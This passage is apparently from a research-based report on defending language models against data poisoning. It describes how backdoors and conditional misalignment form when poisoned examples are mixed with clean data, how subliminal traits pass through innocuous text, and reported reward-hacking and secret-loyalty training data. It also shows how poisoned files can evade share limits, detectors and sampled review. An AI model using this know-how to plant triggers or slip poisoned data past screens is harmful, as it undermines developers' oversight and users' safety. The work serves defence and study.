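A second test, of deception, showed no clear trend as the share of bad data increased. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after training on benign data alone, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The honesty results suggest that 1% bad data can be enough to reduce honesty, but the experiment doesn't establish how the damage varies with the share. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern. There, 1% to 5% bad data caused substantial dishonesty, and reducing the share from 50% improved honesty only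 marginally.

### When the misbehaviour needs a cue

A model can also seem to recover because the test questions don't resemble the bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on files of recipes. Fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each file, and all of them contained a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were safe.

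With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The separation between the two contexts was weaker in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% fish recipes.

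The team then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as Python code, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the file. With that prompt, reducing insecure code from 90% to 20% of the file lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 25.0% to 22.3%, and GPT-4.1's from 43.3% to 31.2%. Some misalignment remained even at 5% insecure code.

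Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples either by becoming worse in general or by learning to behave badly in a particular context. Training on ordinary conversations penalises the general change, because a model that is malicious everywhere will predict them poorly. The penalty is much smaller for malice that appears only around code.

Training on benign data afterwards reduced misaligned answers much more than mixing it in. A GPT-4o model trained first on only insecure code and then on 10,000 benign conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue. That was still about ten times its rate without the cue.

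An experiment by Clarke and colleagues helps explain why benign data sometimes removes misbehaviour and sometimes only confines it. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instruction examples reduced this to 3.4% to 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%.

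Benign data removed the misbehaviour when nothing marked the bad financial examples, but when they had a distinctive system prompt that the benign ones lacked, the same dilution left a backdoor. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with that prompt and at roughly its original rate without it. The prompt asked for a malicious assistant, which could explain some of the effect, but a meaningless tag also produced misaligned answers around 40% of the time in runs with 6,000 financial examples.

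Dubiński and colleagues also found hints in their code experiment that, on some individual questions, misalignment under the coding cue was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. They trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap.

### When poisoned examples need clean ones

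Clarke and colleagues call their finding homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience whose remedies supposedly grow stronger when diluted. Their main experiment uses subliminal learning. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The original model, without that instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers, so the training answers contained no German.

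They then fine-tuned new copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story. A model trained on only 5,000 of Michael's lists always answered in English, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. When the researchers added clean lists to the training file, the models began to answer Michael in German. With 100,000 clean lists, the model answered him in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German, although the poisoned lists made up less than 5% of the file.

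They also varied the mixture while keeping the file at 30,000 examples. The German rate was 0% when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because, in a second set of runs, the rate at 30% was 36.7% and the peak was at 35%.

The effect isn't limited to number lists. The table gives the results of four experiments, each tested on inputs that contained the trigger.

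| What the training could cause | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering Michael in German | 0% (5,000 poisoned) | 72.0% (5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean) |
| Answering Michael like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% (600 poisoned) | 71.9% (600 poisoned, 20,000 clean) |
| Misaligned answers under the training prompt | 6.7% (970 poisoned) | 15.7% (194 poisoned, 776 clean) |
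| An image classifier reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% (500 poisoned) | 60.5% (500 poisoned, 9,000 clean) |

For the 19th-century persona, the poisoned examples gave Michael obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, while the clean ones gave other users names from the same book that are still in use. The percentages are probably too high, because the AI judge that scored the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted for a second model, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

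The misalignment experiment is the most relevant to safety. Its poisoned examples show reward hacking, gaming the way a task is scored instead of doing it well. In one, the task is to write a definition that will be scored on its density of technical terms, and the answer is just a string of such terms. Each poisoned example has an inoculation prompt, a system prompt used in training to request the bad behaviour. Developers hope that the model will link the behaviour to the request and behave well when the request is absent. The clean examples have a normal system prompt and the model's own answers.

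All the training files in this experiment had 970 examples. Under the inoculation prompt, a model trained only on reward hacking gave misaligned answers slightly more often than the untrained model, at 6.7% against 4.3%. When clean examples replaced four-fifths of the reward-hacking ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. The misaligned answers included advice to wait after a child might have swallowed a button battery. Under the normal prompt, this model's rate was 4.5%, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have shown nothing unusual.

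The increase of nine percentage points is modest, and part of it may come from the researchers' choice to report each run at its most misaligned stage. But that choice can't explain most of the increase, because models trained only on clean examples and selected in the same way reached just 5.4%.

In the image experiment, the researchers put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. Without clean examples, the classifier labelled most of these digits as 7 even when they had no patch. Adding the same digits with correct labels and no patch confined this error to patched images. It also made the classifier more likely to label patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although the researchers had never poisoned those digits.

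### Controls and limits

Adding data also makes training longer, which could itself have strengthened the effect. To test this, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, the same number as the largest mixture. It still never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers didn't exceed 4.0% in any run. They didn't repeat this control for the smaller mixtures, but in the misalignment and image experiments every run took the same number of steps.

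The trigger is essential, at least for the number lists. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

The clean data also has to provide a useful contrast. When general instruction data replaced all the clean number lists, the German rate was 0%. In the misalignment experiment, clean examples from four public datasets gave rates between 6.0% and 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for the original clean examples. Ordinary padding may therefore strengthen the harmful examples only a little or not at all. But replacing only half of the clean number lists with instruction data weakened the backdoor without removing it, so unrelated data doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of a good contrast elsewhere in the file.

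Poisoning also needs a minimum number of examples to have an effect. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave a German rate of 18.0%, and 1,500 gave 70.0%. The minimum of about 500 applies to batches of 128 examples. With smaller batches, 500 poisoned examples had no effect, even though training took more steps.

Too much clean data can also undo the effect. Mixing 500 poisoned lists with 25,000 or 50,000 clean ones produced a weak backdoor. Mixing them with 200,000 produced almost none, and only about one batch in three then contained a poisoned example. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Souly and colleagues that the number of training steps that include poison is what matters, because spreading the examples over more steps made them less effective here. Both findings could still be right, since the two teams studied very different kinds of poison.

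A second small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, showed the same rise, from 0% to 98.7%. But it also began to learn the backdoor without clean examples at about 50,000 poisoned lists, and with 200,000 it answered Michael in German every time.

Apart from the image classifier, all these results come from two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the training used LoRA. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights instead, it learned the backdoor in all nine runs but later lost it in six. They haven't tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. They also found no sign of the effect with the risky financial advice, which was already powerful without clean data.

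*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. Regularization is any pressure that keeps a model's changes small or simple. The researchers found that it strengthened hidden influence, although one might expect the reverse. Subliminal learning was typically absent when they trained all the weights, but could be strong when they used LoRA or an explicit penalty on change. Adding more data, which they regard as another form of regularization, also strengthened the hidden influence.

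### A simple model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain their result with a small regression model. Every poisoned list has two features, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael, and the student could learn to link the trait, a tendency to answer in German, to either one. With only poisoned lists, both links fit the data equally well, so training favors the one that requires the smaller change to the student's weights. This is the link to the task, because the network represents the task much more strongly than the name. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the trait doesn't appear there. Adding clean lists, which have the same task without the trait, makes the name the better explanation.

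Let *T* be the part of the trait that the student links to the task and *G* the part that it links to the trigger, with the whole trait equal to 1. The student chooses *T* and *G* to minimise this cost:

n_p(1 − T − G)² + (a + q·n_c)T² + c·G²

The first term measures how badly the student fits the poisoned examples. The other two are the costs of linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to *T* and *G* are both zero, so:

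(a + q·n_c)T = c·G = n_p(1 − T − G)

Solving for *G* gives the share of the trait that the student shows on an ordinary prompt containing the trigger. Clarke and colleagues call it *L*:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *n_p* is the number of poisoned examples, and *n_c* is the number of clean ones.
- *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
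- *a* is the student's resistance to linking the trait to the task. It has the same effect as *a* extra examples of the task without the trait.
- *c* is the corresponding resistance for the trigger. It is much larger than *a*, because a name is a weak feature.

For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. Take 5,000 poisoned examples and *q* = 1. Without clean data:

L = 1 / (1 + 1,500/5,000 + 1,500/50) = 1 / 31.3 ≈ 0.03

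With 100,000 clean examples:

L = 1 / (1 + 1,500/5,000 + 1,500/100,050) ≈ 1 / 1.315 ≈ 0.76

The poisoned examples are the same in both cases, but the student links 3% of the trait to the trigger in the first and 76% in the second. The closeness of 76% to the measured 72.0% means little, because the constants are illustrative and *L* is the strength of a tendency, not the percentage of answers in German.

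Under the formula, clean data also eventually stops helping, because *L* can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much there is. That limit is 0.25 with 500 poisoned examples and 0.77 with 5,000. With 5,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, *L* is already 0.73, so another 80,000 clean examples add very little. This may be one reason why clean data made so little difference to Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned backdoors. Their files already included a correct refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example, which may have provided enough contrast.

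If the poisoned examples have no trigger, *G* disappears from the formula, and clean examples of the same task can only reduce *T*. This is consistent with the weakening Schrodi and colleagues found, although their decline was much steeper than the formula predicts.

Measurements of the internal states of two of the students support the explanation. The researchers found the direction in which the original model's internal state moves when someone tells it to answer in German. Training only on poisoned lists had moved one student's state slightly in that direction for every user. Training on the mixture had moved the other's about six times as far for Michael, and hardly at all for anyone else.

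The model doesn't fit all of the results. In a file of fixed size, it predicts a peak at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% when *q* is 1. The measured peaks were at 30% and 35%, which would require *q* to be between about 0.2 and 0.3, even though the clean and poisoned prompts were almost identical. The model also doesn't explain why too much clean data weakens the backdoor, or why Gemma could learn the backdoor from poisoned lists alone. Clarke and colleagues present the model as a simplified hypothesis.

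### Why testing a subset isn't enough

A subset that looks harmless when tested alone can still matter in the full mixture. Suppose a company checks a contractor's delivery by training a trial model on it. If the delivery were the 5,000 poisoned number lists, the trial model would answer every question in English, and someone reading the lists would see only numbers. The company could then create the backdoor itself by adding the delivery to its own clean lists.

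This could happen without an attacker. Companies often train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. Clarke and colleagues point out that if one of those models has an unwanted trait, its outputs could act as the poison, its subject area as the trigger, and the other models' outputs as the contrasting benign examples. The new model might then show the trait only in that subject area.

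The safest test therefore uses a model trained on the full mixture, and the company has to repeat it when the mixture changes, because new clean data could activate a subset that passed earlier. The test prompts also need to contain the right cue, and Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know which examples are bad is unlikely to guess it. Internal signals like the toxic persona feature may help, since it reacted before the model's answers did, but the researchers who found it already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

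Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as a template that only one supplier uses. This makes sense because their number-list backdoors disappeared without the names, but they haven't tested it as a defence. It also wouldn't remove a trigger that is part of the content, such as fish in a recipe.

The number of harmful examples that researchers find is needed for an attack also depends on how many benign ones are mixed in. If Clarke and colleagues had tested Qwen3-8B only on poisoned lists, they would have concluded that even 100,000 were too few to create a reliable backdoor. When they added 100,000 clean lists, about 500 poisoned ones were enough to start producing one. A screen based on the 100,000 figure would therefore allow about 200 times too many poisoned lists.

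## What does a limit on the share of flagged examples catch?

A share limit acts on flags, and some flags are wrong. To work out what the limit catches, a designer needs to know two things about the detector. The detection rate, *s*, is the probability that it recognises a harmful item, and the false-flag rate, φ, is the probability that it flags a benign one. In a file of *N* items, *D* of them harmful, the detector will flag about *sD* harmful items and φ(*N* − *D*) benign ones. Dividing the total by *N* gives:

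flagged share = [sD + φ(N − D)] / N

The provider rejects the file if this share exceeds the limit, *p*\*.

Without false flags, the share is just *sD*/*N*, and the file passes once *N* reaches *sD*/*p*\*. Suppose the provider wants to keep out *D*₀ poisoned examples, the smallest number shown to work. The limit stops doing this at:

N = sD₀ / p*

With a perfect detector (*s* = 1) and a limit of 1%, a file needs at least 25,000 items to contain a *D*₀ of 250 harmful items and still pass. A file of 20,000 items can contain at most 200 harmful ones, and a file of 100,000 can contain 1,000.

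For fine-tuning attacks that need only ten examples, the 1% limit stops working at 1,000 items, which is a fairly ordinary size for a fine-tuning file. If the detector flags only a fifth of the harmful items, the two sizes fall to 5,000 and 200.

False flags make the limit slightly stricter because they use up part of the allowance. On average, a file passes if it contains no more than *N*(*p*\* − φ)/(*s* − φ) harmful items. For a million items, with *s* at 95%, φ at 0.1% and a 1% limit, this still allows about 9,500 harmful items, or 38 times a *D*₀ of 250. If φ is higher than *p*\*, the provider will usually reject clean files too.

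### Why a few hundred extra flags are hard to notice

Suppose the file of a million items contains 250 harmful ones. The same detector flags about 237 of them, along with about 1,000 benign items. These 1,237 flagged items make up 0.124% of the file, far below the limit. Only about 19% of the flags are correct, even though the detector rarely makes a mistake, because benign items outnumber harmful ones by 4,000 to one.

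A clean file of the same size would produce about 1,000 flags, and chance would typically change that number by only about 32 in either direction (the square root of 1,000). A provider that knew φ exactly could therefore easily detect an excess of 237.

But a clean file with a φ of 0.124% would produce the same number of flags. To tell the two cases apart, the provider might want to know φ to within a tenth of its value. At 95% confidence, that takes about 384 false flags, which means testing roughly 384,000 clean items. These items also have to be the same kind of data as the new file. If 1% of the new file is crime fiction, and the detector wrongly flags 2.5% of crime fiction, that adds 240 flags.

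In a large enough file, even knowing φ exactly doesn't help. A billion clean items would produce about a million false flags, and that number would vary by about 1,000 by chance, so nobody could detect an extra 237.

False-flag rates vary a lot between datasets. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's Moderation API on several training files. It flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a public Nvidia dataset of instructions and answers, including a reflection on death and why people fear it. It flagged nothing in most of the attack files.

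One attack file was HelpSteer data with 1% adversarial examples mixed in. Moderation flagged some of the HelpSteer examples but none of the adversarial ones. A share limit strict enough to reject this file would also have rejected the HelpSteer data on its own, and deleting every flagged example would have left all the adversarial ones in the file.

### Correcting the flagged share

The flagged-share formula can be solved for the true share of harmful items. If *f* is the flagged share, then:

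D/N = (f − φ) / (s − φ)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and widely used in epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models' verdicts and estimates *s* and φ from items that people have labelled.

The correction works reasonably well when harmful items are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) searched for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Its detector flagged 26.1% of the skills. On a labelled set of 200, it caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 benign ones. The corrected share was 26.5%, close to the raw share.

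Eight false flags in 137 items could come from a true false-flag rate between about 3% and 11%. This would move the corrected share to between 29% and 21%, so the estimate is still useful. But the same uncertainty would be too large to estimate a harmful share of 0.025%, as in the file of a million.

The correction can also produce a negative number. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge with a false-flag rate of 3.2% decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. When it flagged less than 3.2% of a set, the researchers recorded the corrected share as zero. Anyone screening for rare poison this way would get many zeros, which would be little evidence that the data was clean.

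### The case for share limits

False flags are also the best argument for a share limit, because a fixed limit on the number of flags would reject any large enough file. At a φ of 0.1%, a clean file of 250,000 items would reach 250 flags. A share limit set well above φ lets clean files of any size through.

A share limit can also avoid blocking customers who have a good reason to use unpleasant data. The academic in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* who wanted to classify political discourse also tried a public benchmark of tweets, and OpenAI rejected that too. Removing the offending examples would have made the results no longer comparable with earlier ones. Another developer in the thread had the same trouble with election campaign emails. A high share limit might have let these files through.

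A share limit also bounds damage that depends on the share, such as the general loss of quality that Halder and colleagues measured. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) reports that the alignment of GPT-2, an early and very small language model, failed suddenly once the poisoned data passed a critical threshold. A share limit could prevent this if the threshold is a share of the data, but not if it is a number of examples.

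A provider can keep most of these advantages by having people review the flagged items and counting only the ones they confirm as harmful. The table compares three rules for the file of a million items. The thresholds are invented, and the reviewers are assumed to make no mistakes.

| Rule | Clean file | File with 250 harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if more than 1% is flagged | 0.100%, accepts | 0.124%, accepts |
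| Reject at 250 flags | About 1,000, rejects | About 1,237, rejects |
| Reject at 25 confirmed harmful items | 0, accepts | About 237, rejects |

Only the last rule separates the two files. With review, a false flag means some extra reading rather than the loss of an honest customer's training job. A reviewer can also see that an abusive tweet labelled "abusive" is there to train a classifier, which a detector might miss. At a minute per item, reading 1,237 items takes about 21 hours, which seems reasonable for a company about to train on a million examples. But a billion items would produce a million false flags, and the company would have to add a more accurate second detector or have people read only a random sample.

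The confirmed count leaves out items the detector missed. Dividing that count by *s* estimates the total, so 237 confirmed items at an *s* of 0.95 implies about 250. If *s* were 20%, reviewers would confirm about 50 of the 250 and never see the other 200. The file would still exceed the limit of 25, so a count of confirmed items can work even with a poor detector. But this assumes the detector misses items independently. If an attacker wrote all 250 in the same style, the detector might miss every one.

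Some auditing software already provides the information needed to apply a count limit. *Safactory* (2026) describes a tool with 23 checkers for problems such as toxicity, leaked personal data and backdoors in training data. The tool combines their results into one weighted safety score for the dataset, but also reports details of each sample. A company could review those samples and count the confirmed problems, rather than accept any dataset with a high enough score.

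### How well do detectors recognise single items?

Published detection rates vary widely, sometimes even for the same detector. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, on 935 harmful prompts and 510 benign ones. The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

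Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts during training. The new prompts may also have been harder, because many presented a harmful request as business or research. Either way, the public score would have badly misled anyone who used it as *s* for prompts like these.

The Llama Guard models in this study allowed 97% to 99% of benign prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. But one of them, Llama-Guard-3-1B, blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). The medical result may be higher partly because that test measured the guard together with a chat model, which could also refuse questions.

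The medical test also shows how much φ depends on the detector. Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked 6.4% of benign clinical questions, while Google's ShieldGemma-2B blocked 1.3% of them and over 98% of the harmful ones. Under a 5% share limit, a file of only these benign questions would probably fail with Llama-Guard-3-1B and pass with ShieldGemma-2B.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) investigated why detectors do worse on unfamiliar data. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and were trained on 18 datasets of harmful and benign prompts. Fomin measured their accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random benign one. For one model, the AUC was 0.996 on new items from the training datasets but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage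 points.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets instead of the harm. If every email in the training data comes from a benign collection, for example, a classifier can do well by treating anything formatted like an email as safe. Several standard remedies failed to close the gap. Even the lower AUC may overstate how well a screen would work, because it averages over all cut-offs. A screen for rare items has to use a cut-off that produces very few false flags, and *s* can be much lower there.

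General-purpose language models can also act as judges, but they aren't always better. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked conversations with AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect, and in one test it flagged nothing. When a judge misses this much, a flagged share near zero is almost no evidence of how many defects there are.

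### Reading the dataset with a language model

Lamerton and Roger tested a judge on data for training a model to be secretly loyal to a politician. They took 100 random conversations from each of three mixtures and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was as training data. The prompt didn't mention politicians or loyalty.

| Poisoned share | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
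|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The flags became less reliable as the data became more diluted, but constant error rates are enough to explain the whole decline. Each sample had two false flags, so φ was about 2%. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, and the monitor gave nine of them the top rating, so *s* was roughly 40%. Both estimates are very rough because there were so few conversations.

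A monitor with the same error rates would work poorly if only 250 items in a million were poisoned. It would flag about 100 poisoned items and 20,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to trigger an investigation. That is reasonable if someone reads the flagged conversations, but a random sample of 100 from the full million would have only a 2.5% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned items.

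Still, reading the data worked better than questioning the finished models. The researchers tried five standard ways of getting a model to reveal a hidden goal, and none exposed the loyalty in any model unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about.

### Auditing agents

An agent can combine the two approaches. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They ran it 20 times on each of eight attacks and five benign jobs.

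With all its tools, the agent caught the attack in 56.2% of audits at a false-positive rate of 1%. When it could only look at training examples one at a time, it caught 23.1%. The HelpSteer file with 1% adversarial data was especially hard to flag until the agent could have another model read the whole file in chunks and summarise anything suspicious. An agent that opens a few lines of a diluted file will probably see only benign ones.

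Repeated audits also helped. In a simpler version of the audit, the agent could read examples and question the models. One audit of this kind caught 5.6% of attacks with no false positives, but the rate rose to 49.4% when another agent reviewed ten of these audits and then investigated further. Each simple audit cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning, so ten would still be fairly cheap.

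False positives are a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 jobs, the agent with all its tools would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct. Some of the "false positives" in the study were benign jobs that had accidentally weakened the model's safeguards. A provider might want to catch those too, but it shouldn't treat the customer as an attacker.

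The 1% false-positive rate is uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of just five benign jobs. Tests on whole models or datasets often have this problem. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for finding fine-tuned models that have been poisoned on particular tasks. The method gave no false positives on six models trained on clean chat data, but its developers acknowledge that six are too few to estimate a rate. If the true rate were 39%, a test of six clean models would still give no false positives about 5% of the time.

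### When harmful items look harmless

A detection rate measured on openly harmful text may not apply to poisoned examples. In most of the attack files that Egler and colleagues tested, each example looked harmless on its own, and only the full set trained the model to misbehave. The Moderation API's *s* for those examples was zero, regardless of how well it detects hate speech.

Better detectors may find some of these examples, but others may have no visible sign. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested this with subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated data. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as how microscopes work, several times each. An AI judge removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references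 to dolphins.

The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. This copy chose dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The effect was almost as large, at 18.1 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. A second AI judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases on unrelated subjects.

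A fondness for dolphins is harmless, and the effect varied even among animals. It was 11.1 points for eagles, only two or three for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Gisler and colleagues also always used the same model as teacher and student, so they don't know whether the trait would pass between different models. But other researchers have transmitted broader misalignment through lists of numbers, so a harmful trait might spread through paraphrases too.

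If a detector can't tell poisoned paraphrases from clean ones, it flags both at the same rate, and *s* equals φ. The flagged-share formula then becomes:

[φD + φ(N − D)] / N = φ

When poisoned and clean items are flagged at the same rate, the expected share of flagged items doesn't depend on how many are poisoned. No limit on that share can then separate a clean file from a poisoned one, and human review won't help if the reviewers can't see a difference either. The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails, because its denominator, *s* − φ, is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction is already unstable when that difference is small.

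Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. A company can do both with its own synthetic data, or require a contractor to do so. This is much harder with text from the web.

### Measuring the detection rate

To measure *s*, a designer runs the detector on items known to be harmful and counts the misses. Even a perfect result on a short test leaves some doubt, because a detector with an *s* of 98% could easily miss nothing.

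If the true rate is *s* and the items are independent, the chance of no misses in *m* items is *s*^*m*. At an *s* of 99%, the chance of no misses in 299 items is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A lower *s* would make a perfect result even less likely, so no misses in 299 items supports an *s* of at least 99% at 95% confidence.

| Harmful items tested, with no misses | Lowest *s* supported at 95% confidence |
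|---|---|
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, if a test has no misses, the highest plausible miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of items tested. Showing a 99% catch rate takes 299 items with no misses, or 473 with one miss. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports 52 catches out of 63, which is a measured rate of 82.5% but supports a lower bound of only about 73%. The designer of a cautious screen should use the lower bound.

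The test has to cover the whole procedure, including any human review. If the detector flags 95% of harmful items and reviewers confirm 90% of those, the overall *s* is 85.5%. The test items should also be new to the detector, since it may have been trained on public ones. 299 variations on the same prompt aren't 299 independent tests, because a detector that flags one will probably flag the rest.

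Above all, the result applies only to the population the test items came from. A perfect score on 299 violent prompts supports a high *s* for similar violent prompts, but not for insecure code or faithful paraphrases. A designer can test several kinds of harmful item separately and plan for the lowest *s*. Fomin's method of leaving out one whole dataset at a time is a good way to estimate how the detector will perform on an unfamiliar source. But an attacker can choose a kind of poison that no one has tested, and the designer then has to assume a value for *s*.

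## How does acceptance sampling bound the chance of missing harmful examples?

A company that can't afford to have people read a whole dataset can have them read a random sample. The sample may contain nothing harmful even though the dataset does. A designer can use acceptance sampling, a branch of statistics, to calculate this risk and choose a sample large enough to keep it below a set limit.

Acceptance sampling comes from telephone manufacturing. According to the American Society for Quality, Harold Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories developed its basic concepts. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Dodge and Romig aimed to protect buyers from poor-quality batches at the lowest possible inspection cost.

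### Lots, samples and two kinds of risk

A lot is a collection of items that a supplier submits for inspection together, such as a crate of lamps or a contractor's delivery of training data. The inspector draws *n* items at random and accepts the lot if at most *c* of them are defective. Statisticians call this an (*n*, *c*) plan, where *c* is the acceptance number.

The inspector can make two mistakes, accepting a bad lot or rejecting a good one. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines each risk at a particular share of defects:

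- The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is a high share of defects that the buyer wants to keep out. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot with that share. In a data screen, this is the miss probability, β.
- The acceptable quality limit (AQL) is a low share that the buyer will tolerate. The producer's risk, α, is the chance of rejecting a lot with that share.

Typical values for both risks range from 1% to 20%.

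An operating characteristic curve plots the chance of accepting a lot against the share of its items that are defective. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the curve for a plan in which an inspector samples 52 items and accepts the lot if at most 3 are defective. Under this plan, the inspector accepts 99.8% of lots that are 1% defective, 73.9% of lots that are 5% defective and 22.3% of lots that are 10% defective. The chance of acceptance falls gradually, so no single defect rate separates the lots that pass from those that fail.

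Several plans can give the buyer the same protection but require different amounts of inspection. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares plans for lots of 1,000 items. Each plan has a 10% chance of accepting a lot that is 3% defective. When a sample fails, the inspector checks the rest of the lot. The table gives the results for a good supplier, whose products are 0.45% defective on average.

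| Sample size | Defects allowed | Chance that the sample fails | Average items inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |

Allowing no defects requires the smallest sample, but the inspector must then check more than a quarter of this supplier's lots in full. The plan that requires the least inspection overall allows two defects.

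For training data, the best acceptance number depends on the type of harmful example being screened for. An honest contractor's delivery should contain no deliberately poisoned examples, so a plan that allows none will rarely reject an honest delivery. But many honest deliveries will contain a few abusive comments. A company screening for those can follow Dodge and Romig and respond to a failed sample by inspecting the delivery more fully instead of rejecting it.

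Inspectors often take their sampling plans from published standards. In 1950, the US military combined several sets of wartime tables into one standard. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, this became the basis of ANSI Z1.4 in the United States and ISO 2859 internationally. These standards start from the AQL and are designed for a steady series of lots from one supplier, with stricter sampling when quality drops. A separate standard for isolated lots, ISO 2859-2 (ISO, 2020), is based on a "limiting quality" much like the LTPD.

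All these plans measure quality as the share of items that are defective, which works for lamps because someone who buys twice as many can expect twice as many duds. A share is the wrong measure for a backdoor that needs about 250 poisoned examples whether the dataset contains a hundred thousand items or a hundred million.

### The chance of accepting a lot

Suppose a lot has ten items, two of them harmful, and an inspector reads three at random. The first item is harmless with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are harmless, and then six of the remaining eight. The chance of seeing nothing harmful is:

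8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 ≈ 0.467

For a general formula, let *N* be the number of items in the lot and *D* the number of harmful ones, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples. To build a sample with exactly *d* harmful items, choose *d* from the *D* harmful ones and the other *n* − *d* from the *N* − *D* harmless ones. The probability of getting such a sample is:

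P(d) = C(D, d) × C(N − D, n − d) / C(N, n)

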